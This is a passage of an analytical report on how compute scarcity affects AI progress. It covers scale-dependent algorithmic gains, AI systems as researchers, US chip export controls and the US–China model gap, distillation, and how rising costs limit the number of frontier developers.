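The transformer's advantage grew as the researchers increased the compute. They describe this with a function f(C): a new method that uses C / f(C) operations does as well as the old method with C. Suppose the old method's error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, falls in proportion to C^(−a), and the new method's in proportion to C^(−b). Then:

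f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If b is larger than a, the saving keeps growing with the size of the run. Together, the innovations in the study cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20 at 10¹⁶ operations and about 3,360 at 1.3×10²², a typical scale for notable models in 2023. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352 to the larger saving, a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The first two gains depend on the size of the run and make up 88 percent of the total on a log scale.

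Some of the measured progress in methods therefore came from growth in compute. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year even if nobody invents anything. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same relationship implies that the advantage would rise by 37 percent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the advantage would not grow in either case.

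It is therefore probably too optimistic to forecast that methods will keep improving at the historical rate while compute growth slows. Under that assumption, the earlier calculation gave a slowdown of 24 percent, instead of 43 percent, when compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers might also have made LSTMs work better at large scale if they had kept trying. The study ends in 2023 and did not test data quality. Ho thinks better data might account for most of the progress but is not fully convinced, because neither data nor scale clearly explains the whole gain.

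The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, tests how much people can achieve with few chips. Programmers compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100s, the same hardware as in Barnett's cap. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the compute needed fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Better data would raise the annual rate to about 2.2-fold. The improvements worked almost as well in a model 12 times larger, but the contest's founder doubts that all of them will work at greater scale.

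Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argues that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop as well as to validate. The transformer doesn't fit this claim well, since eight chips were enough to show its advantage. The greater danger for a developer short of compute is that it would probably drop a method that looks useless in a small test before finding out what the method could do in a large model.

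### Why the same data give two opposite answers

More researchers could partly make up for fewer experiments by designing them better and learning more from the results. The elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ, measures how far this works. Whitfill and Wu derive two estimates of σ from the same data, 2.58 and −0.10 (effectively zero).

Their basic model treats each unit of compute as equally useful, whatever the size of the frontier models:

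ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and developers bought far more of it per employee. They seem to have readily substituted compute for labor. If compute became 10 times cheaper and developers used 380 times as much per employee, the elasticity of substitution (σ) would be 2.58, because 10^2.58 is about 380.

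The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, so the price of an experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a frontier run. That price rose faster than wages, because training runs grew much faster than chips became cheaper. Developers still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. They probably had no good substitute for it, so the estimate of σ is near zero.

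The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute also pushes this estimate toward zero. The second model uses training compute as an explanatory variable for a figure that Whitfill and Wu calculated from training compute. Training compute therefore accounts for nearly all the variation and leaves little for prices to explain, whatever the true value of σ.

The estimate of 2.58 is probably too high. It treats the whole rise in compute per employee as a response to prices, but developers also bought more compute because larger models worked better and investors offered them more money.

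Whether a developer short of compute can make up for it with more staff depends on σ. If compute is 60 percent of its research costs and it loses a third of that compute, it would need about 60 percent more staff with σ at 2.58. With σ at 0.61, a value that Tadepalli takes from a model of AI automation, it would need 2.5 times its original staff. With σ at zero, no number of researchers would be enough. The true value depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, and scale-dependent gains are a reason to expect that the predictions are often poor.

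### AI systems as researchers

AI could supply much of the extra research labor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI model proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single H100. The model then uses the results to choose the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

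Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts with about 43 percent as much compute, which makes it 2.3 times as efficient (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. At the recent pace, AI researchers would become 1.5 times as efficient in less than two months, which would offset losing a third of a developer's experiment compute.

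Other results from the same study suggest a smaller benefit. AI models have become much quicker at matching a good human result, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, nor did any of the human submissions.

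The tasks are also easier than frontier research because each gives quick, reliable feedback on a single chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real or random, and one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment to check.

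TasteVal also gives the AI a problem to work on, while a real research team has to choose one. Skill at choosing problems is hard to score. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, where the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, human researchers agree with the answer key only an estimated 77 percent of the time.

A developer can also give an AI researcher more time to think between experiments. This made Claude Opus 5.0 about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, though the confidence interval for the gain includes zero, and it raised the total cost by 53 percent. AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer short of compute has to split it between running more researchers and running more experiments.

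Tadepalli models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough (which Tadepalli calls capability), or the tasks that only people can do would hold up progress. It would also have to get more work out of each unit of inference compute quickly enough (efficiency), or the fixed supply of chips could not run enough AI researchers.

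For efficiency, the condition compares two yearly growth rates in logarithms:

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

A result above 1 means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which supplies enough extra AI labor for the next doubling. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent reflects the spread of published estimates and isn't a forecast of how likely an acceleration is.

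The efficiency result depends on disputed rates of algorithmic progress. The ratio of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. It would be about 1.4 with only the estimate for running open models, and about 0.1 with only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, which a developer short of chips would probably cut early. It therefore shows that AI labor might sustain progress on a fixed supply of chips only if a shortage of compute for experiments does not limit it first.

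### Does scarcity speed up efficiency work?

Barnett suggests that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that are cheaper to develop. The best-known test of this kind of response is Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which used US patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil shocks, to see how inventors reacted to higher energy prices. In the long run, a 10 percent price increase raised the share of patents in energy technologies by about 3.5 percent, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. Inventors also produced more when they had useful earlier discoveries to build on, so high prices were only part of the cause.

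At the same elasticity, a 50 percent rise in the price of compute would increase efficiency work by about 15 percent. If methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year and the extra work brought a proportional gain, they would improve 4.2-fold a year. A developer that had lost a third of its compute would then need about two years to make up the difference. But extra effort usually brings a less than proportional gain, and this developer would also have fewer chips for experiments. AI developers might respond faster than energy companies did, since they can change their research plans within weeks.

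A higher price for compute may not make efficiency more valuable. A method that saves 10 percent of a developer's compute is worth 10 percent of its compute bill. If the developer has a fixed budget, the price increase does not change its bill, so the method saves no more money than before. If it keeps buying the same amount of compute, its bill rises by 50 percent and it has more reason to economize, but it has not lost any compute. A quantity limit can create a stronger incentive, because better methods become the only way to get more out of a fixed supply. The closest example of such a limit is the export controls on DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

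AI methods can improve quickly even when compute is not scarce. They improved several-fold a year while training compute also grew several-fold a year and became cheaper. Developers already have strong reasons to save compute, since it is their largest expense and they can use any chips they free up to serve customers or run experiments.

### Smaller bills or larger models

When a developer finds a more efficient method, it can buy fewer chips or train a larger model. The choice depends on e, the elasticity of its demand for effective compute. If a method doubles what each chip can do, the price of effective compute halves. The developer then buys 2^e times as much effective compute, which takes 2^(e − 1) times as many chips. It buys 29 percent fewer chips if e is 0.5, the same number if e is 1, and twice as many if e is 2.

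Developers have behaved as if their elasticity were at least 1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Over the same period, better methods were reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Revenue and investment were also rising, so efficiency may not have caused the growth in compute, but the savings did not reduce total spending. Some new methods also increase the need for compute elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would, but these models cost much more to run.

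More efficient inference could protect research from a price increase if customers did not use more of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. If prices had been 50 percent higher, the same budget would have bought only as much compute as $4.5 billion did at the actual prices. Serving the same customers would have left 55 percent less compute for research and training. If Anthropic had also halved the compute needed for each answer, the reduction would have been 22 percent.

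Businesses and developers increased their use of OpenAI's models 2.5-fold in about five months to March 2026. With growth that fast, doubling the efficiency of inference would free no compute for research unless the AI company also limited use or raised prices.

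## China under chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, deliberately making compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. Even so, by most measures the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the American frontier. Chinese developers got this close with far fewer chips, but they also had stronger American models to learn from.

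### Four years of changing rules

The first rules banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matches the H100's processing speed but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later the US government banned the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has plenty of memory but only about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed.

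In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system, according to Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the much faster H200 for 25 percent. Such charges act as a price increase, but Nvidia still needed licenses, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of its chips.

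The rules became stricter in 2026. On May 31 the United States began requiring licenses for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. The November rule that added Malaysia and four other countries also restricted remote access by requiring suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

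The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That many chips would need about five months to repeat the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

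### The gap in compute

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts worldwide sales since 2022 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 5 percent is about 1 million. That figure excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total. China therefore had slightly less than 2 million in all, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had.

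ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a higher total, about 2.8 million, from how much compute Chinese companies need. A separate supply-based estimate gave nearly the same figure, although errors in the two could have canceled out.

The largest sites differ even more. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

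The table uses training compute and index scores from Epoch AI's US–China comparison. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 |
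| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 145 |

The Beijing developer Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, and the model scored 19 points higher. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi and scored only 5 points higher than it.

Training compute barely changed between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but the score rose by nearly 6 points in less than ten months, about half the frontier's usual rate of progress. Chinese models therefore improved considerably without larger training runs, although these figures exclude the compute developers used for experiments.

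### The gap in capability

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison ends in December 2025.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, slightly further behind than in October 2025. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

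The same comparison gives an average gap of 8 points, which would take the frontier about seven months to gain at its usual rate. The two estimates of the lag differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps as new models come out. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the lag depends on whether one counts from the model that scored just above or the one that scored just below. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored higher and eight months after GPT-5 scored slightly lower.

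In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model lagged less in cybersecurity than overall.

| Chinese model and test | Release | Similar US model | Lag |
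|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The gap is largest on tests that developers haven't seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public questions can end up in training data, and a developer can choose which public results to report.

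The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the scale used. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. When two models score above 90 percent, a small difference in their scores can hide a large difference in how well they solve hard problems.

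Observers disagreed about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six, and said it did better on benchmarks than in use.

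Government tests support the more cautious view, at least for cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on about 20. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model on one index within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

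It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models' lag in cybersecurity had fallen from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. On Epoch AI's broader index, the gap has widened slightly.

### What Chinese developers say limits them

In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Sanderson and colleagues). In December 2025 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having been trained with less compute than leading closed models.

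Moonshot's staff said in a Reddit Q&A in November 2025 that they trained on H800s and had fewer and weaker chips than American developers. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of the team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at less than 20 percent.

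Companies have reason to blame a lag on something outside their control. But by making these comments, they also admitted to customers and investors that they were behind, and the comments fit the estimates of how few chips China has. The situation Alibaba described differs from the American shortages of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic limited customers' use while keeping a large share of their compute for research.

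### DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta used 30.8 million on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments that led to the final model, and some observers doubt it.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic. It also saves memory by compressing the intermediate results it stores while processing text. To make up for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled data transfers during calculations and reserved part of each chip to manage them. They would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted chips, so the shortage clearly led to this efficiency work.

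But most of the 11-fold saving probably came from mixture-of-experts designs, which researchers at Google had developed years before the controls. Sanderson and colleagues attribute about a sevenfold gain to these designs, which Llama 3.1 did not use. The shortage gave DeepSeek a stronger reason to apply known methods well, but the company might have used many of them anyway.

Chinese developers may still have an advantage at a given amount of compute. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out within two weeks of each other in summer 2025, and their training runs were nearly the same size. Qwen3 scored almost 6 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Better methods could explain the difference, but so could distillation or more training on the kinds of questions in public benchmarks.

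Efficiency also helps in serving customers. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

The many methods DeepSeek published reduced the cost of reaching a given level of capability. But American developers could use the same methods on far more chips, so publishing them could not give China a lasting lead.

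### Chips made in China

Chinese factories can make processors for Huawei's Ascend chips, but they are short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has barred suppliers from exporting to China since December 2024. Wing VC estimates that memory will limit output in 2026 to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips of the Ascend 910C class. Each has roughly 0.8 times the processing speed of an H100, so a year's output would be 200,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the about 1.3 million that OpenAI added in 2025.

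If China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, China would need another 3.2 million to keep its share. Domestic production at the rate Wing VC gives would supply only 6 to 8 percent of that.

China has built some large systems from domestic chips. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 such chips in Zhengzhou. Li's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, reports that the cluster could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens if it were used for nothing else. Li's article presents electricity as a major American weakness, but electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, and cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

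### Renting and smuggling foreign chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lowest figure would add about a third to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute in China, and the highest would make most comparisons of US and Chinese compute wrong.

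The new rule immediately affected this business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business companies had delayed or canceled since the rule took effect. That is roughly what a gigawatt of AI computing earns in a year. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and use foreign data centers to serve customers.

Smuggling is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Part of the evidence comes from trade records. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each with their servers and cooling,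 that would be about 1.1 million chips. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power.

### Learning from American models

The data for distillation is cheap. At $20 per million tokens, a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would cost $20,000. The developer still has to train its own large model on this data, but it can skip many of the experiments and practice runs that the stronger model's developer needed to produce good answers.

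On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs, which could undercut the chip controls.

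Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

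Test results provide some indirect evidence of distillation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could help explain Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity. A model trained on another model's answers should do best on the kinds of questions its developer asked. Thezvi similarly judged Kimi K3 closer to the frontier in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most, than in the initial training, which takes the most compute. Training on public benchmarks could also produce this pattern.

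Prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

### Why a leader would find it harder

A follower can read about methods that already work, distill stronger models, and avoid approaches that have failed for others. The leader has to run the failed experiments too. China's short lag may therefore make a shortage of compute look less harmful than it would be for the leading developers.

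MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, which shows how large a follower's advantage could be. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute, the ratio between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5, could match the leader's model in 8 to 12 months. A leader whose compute was cut by the same factor could rely only on its own improvements in methods. If those made training 3.5 times as efficient each year, it would need more than two years to make up the loss, and running fewer experiments would slow it further. MIRI's estimate may partly reflect the progress of Chinese models, so it is not independent evidence.

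A steady lag also doesn't show that Chinese developers have enough compute to progress at that speed on their own. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new methods and models to learn from, and would probably slow down too, even with the same number of chips.

If costs rose for only one American developer, it could fall behind and then learn from the others. If costs rose for every leading developer, none of them would have a stronger model to copy.

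American developers under the same chip limits might use each chip better than Chinese developers have, because OpenAI and Anthropic have far more revenue and more unpublished methods than their Chinese competitors. Z.ai, which makes GLM, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025.

### A higher price or a limit on quantity?

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States. A premium of that size delays a buyer with a fixed budget by about three months if its compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year.

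The shortage as a whole may be larger. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had typically accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If Chinese companies had kept that share of the world's compute, they would have had 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, instead of 2 to 2.8 million. On a fixed budget, a price increase of about 40 to 150 percent on every chip would have caused the same shortfall. This comparison is rough, because Chinese companies might not have matched the growth in American spending.

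The more important difference is that export controls can slow the growth of compute for years, while a one-time price increase causes a fixed delay. When memory became more expensive in 2026, Microsoft and Meta raised their budgets. When demand grows in China, a company with more money can outbid another Chinese company, but the country's total compute grows only if companies smuggle in more chips, rent more abroad or make more in China. The United States can restrict smuggling and renting, and Chinese factories can expand only slowly.

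Even so, the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from making better models. Their effect also depends on enforcement. A third of China's compute may be smuggled, and renting compute abroad stayed legal for most of the period. A stricter limit could have a much larger effect.

### What might have happened without the controls

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have progressed with free access to chips, and comparing its progress with earlier years helps little. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models starts in 2023, so there is no record of the gap before the controls.

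Without the controls, China might still have trailed because its developers earned less and raised less money, or it might have taken the lead, since its researchers did well with so little compute. The controls changed what Chinese companies did by giving them more reason to save compute, use Huawei's chips and distill American models. Some of that work might not have happened otherwise, so it is wrong to attribute the whole lag to the controls.

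The timing of the controls adds to the uncertainty. Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023, and DeepSeek was still using them to train a leading model a year later. The effects of the later bans would have appeared gradually as those chips aged and American developers built much larger clusters. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should be a better test, because it removes a large source of compute on a known date. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 and 2028 while distillation continues as before, that would be stronger evidence that compute limits their progress.

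## Rising costs and the number of frontier developers

The export controls raised costs for Chinese developers but not for their American rivals. Some other cost increases burden small developers more than large ones. Such uneven increases can drive companies out of frontier development even if total compute hardly changes.

### One legal bill and two developers

Suppose two developers each owe $1.5 billion for copyright infringement, the amount of Anthropic's settlement. One spends $30 billion a year and the other $3 billion, and both spend 60 percent of it on compute. Neither can raise more money, so each covers the bill by buying less compute that year.

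| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 50% |
| Compute it can still buy | $16.5 billion of $18 billion | $0.3 billion of $1.8 billion |
| Delay from the bill, with compute growing 5× a year | 20 days | 13 months |
| Delay from a 10% rise in the price of compute | 22 days | 22 days |

The price increase sets both developers back equally, but the legal bill would probably force the small one to sell itself or close. Copyright damages can have this effect because courts base them on the number of works copied, and a small developer may have copied as many books as a large one. Penalties charged per user depend more on a company's size. Lawmakers can also spare small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, puts its strictest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

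Companies that can pay a fixed cost have little reason to compete differently afterward. In the model from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a fixed cost common to all suppliers doesn't affect which option a supplier chooses, unless the cost is large enough to change who takes part. A developer that can borrow gains as much from its next thousand chips after paying a settlement as it did before.

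### Why a larger market may not have more companies

The economist John Sutton studied how sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it leaves, limit the number of companies in a market. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate the simplest version as a formula:

N = √(S / σ)

N is the number of companies the market can support, S is the size of the market and σ is the sunk cost of entering it. The number of companies doubles if the market quadruples in size and halves if the entry cost quadruples.

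The result changes when companies can attract customers by spending more on quality. Once the market is large enough, they put the extra revenue into better products, so the cost of competing rises along with sales. In Ford and Stern's example, the number of companies peaks at about three and then slowly falls, even though the market keeps growing. For a very large market, Sutton's equations reduce to:

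N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

Here γ measures how steeply cost rises with quality. In Ford and Stern's example γ is 2, so doubling quality multiplies the cost by about four, and the number of companies approaches 2.6.

This formula includes neither the entry cost nor the price of quality. On this account, if chips become twice as expensive, each company spends as much as before and gets half the compute, which makes everyone's models worse but leaves the number of companies unchanged. A fixed legal bill would drive companies out mainly when the market is still small, because it matters less as the market grows.

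The formula gives a rough figure for AI if customers value a model in proportion to its time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.454, which means that doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much training compute. That makes γ about 2.2, and the number of companies approaches 2.7. This is not a forecast, because the formula assumes that all companies are alike and all customers want the same thing. But it shows how AI revenue could grow enormously without making room for more frontier developers.

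Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested Sutton's predictions and found support for most of them. Markets where companies compete through advertising or research were more concentrated, and market growth did less to open them to new companies. The film industry had a similar history. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* describes how European films at times made up half the US market in the 1900s but had almost disappeared from it by 1920. Film companies spent more and more as the American market grew, and eight survivors came to dominate the industry worldwide.

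### What makes entry into AI expensive

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, applied similar reasoning to AI. Training a large model has a high fixed cost, adapting it to a field has a smaller one, and each answer costs little. They concluded that the number of developers a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast". But the market was also growing, and they could not say whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

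Since then, frontier companies' revenue has grown faster than the cost of training, rising 4.7-fold in 2025 compared with about 3.5-fold a year for training costs. At those rates, under Sutton's simple formula, the market could support 16 percent more companies each year. In the version with competition over quality, developers would spend the extra revenue on larger training runs, and the market could support no more companies than before.

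Data and staff add to the cost of entry. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, so having to pay for data disadvantages them less than it does a startup. Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them.

If memory stays expensive, the barrier to entry could rise further. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion in 2030, up from $1.5 billion in 2026, or $38 billion if the memory shortage continues. Both scenarios assume that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year whatever it costs. If the cost of a run were a fixed entry cost that every developer had to pay, an increase from $18 billion to $38 billion would reduce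 the number of developers from five to three or four. In practice, some would probably train smaller models instead of leaving.

### Who left and who became dependent

Three well-funded startups gave up much of their independence in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, in a deal that included a $650 million license. Amazon made a similar agreement with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing at the frontier played an important part in these deals.

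xAI's merger into SpaceX in February 2026 is harder to interpret. In May, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. That could look like a retreat from the frontier. But Elon Musk said xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes a new model, Grok 5, as being in training there. The technical problems at Colossus 1 that Constantin reported also gave xAI a reason to rent it out that had little to do with cost.

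The merger with SpaceX probably made xAI better able to pay for frontier AI. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That figure includes revenue from Grok, rent from data centers, and sales from Cursor, a coding company SpaceX bought. SpaceX plans about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027 and has 3.6 gigawatts under construction (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026, *Elon Is Doing It Again*).

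The arrangement also makes Anthropic dependent on a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, up to 30 percent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. SpaceX can withdraw that capacity at short notice. Alderson notes that Google rents from SpaceX too, so a company whose own models are falling behind can still control compute that its rivals need.

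### How many frontier developers remain

Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as the sole leader in September 2023. By November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic had models of similar quality. On a website where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the leading model had only a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth.

There are between three and five frontier developers in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the five developers with the most compute, and they have the strongest public models. Microsoft and Amazon may also have enough compute to join them, but Epoch AI does not know how much of it they devote to their own frontier models.

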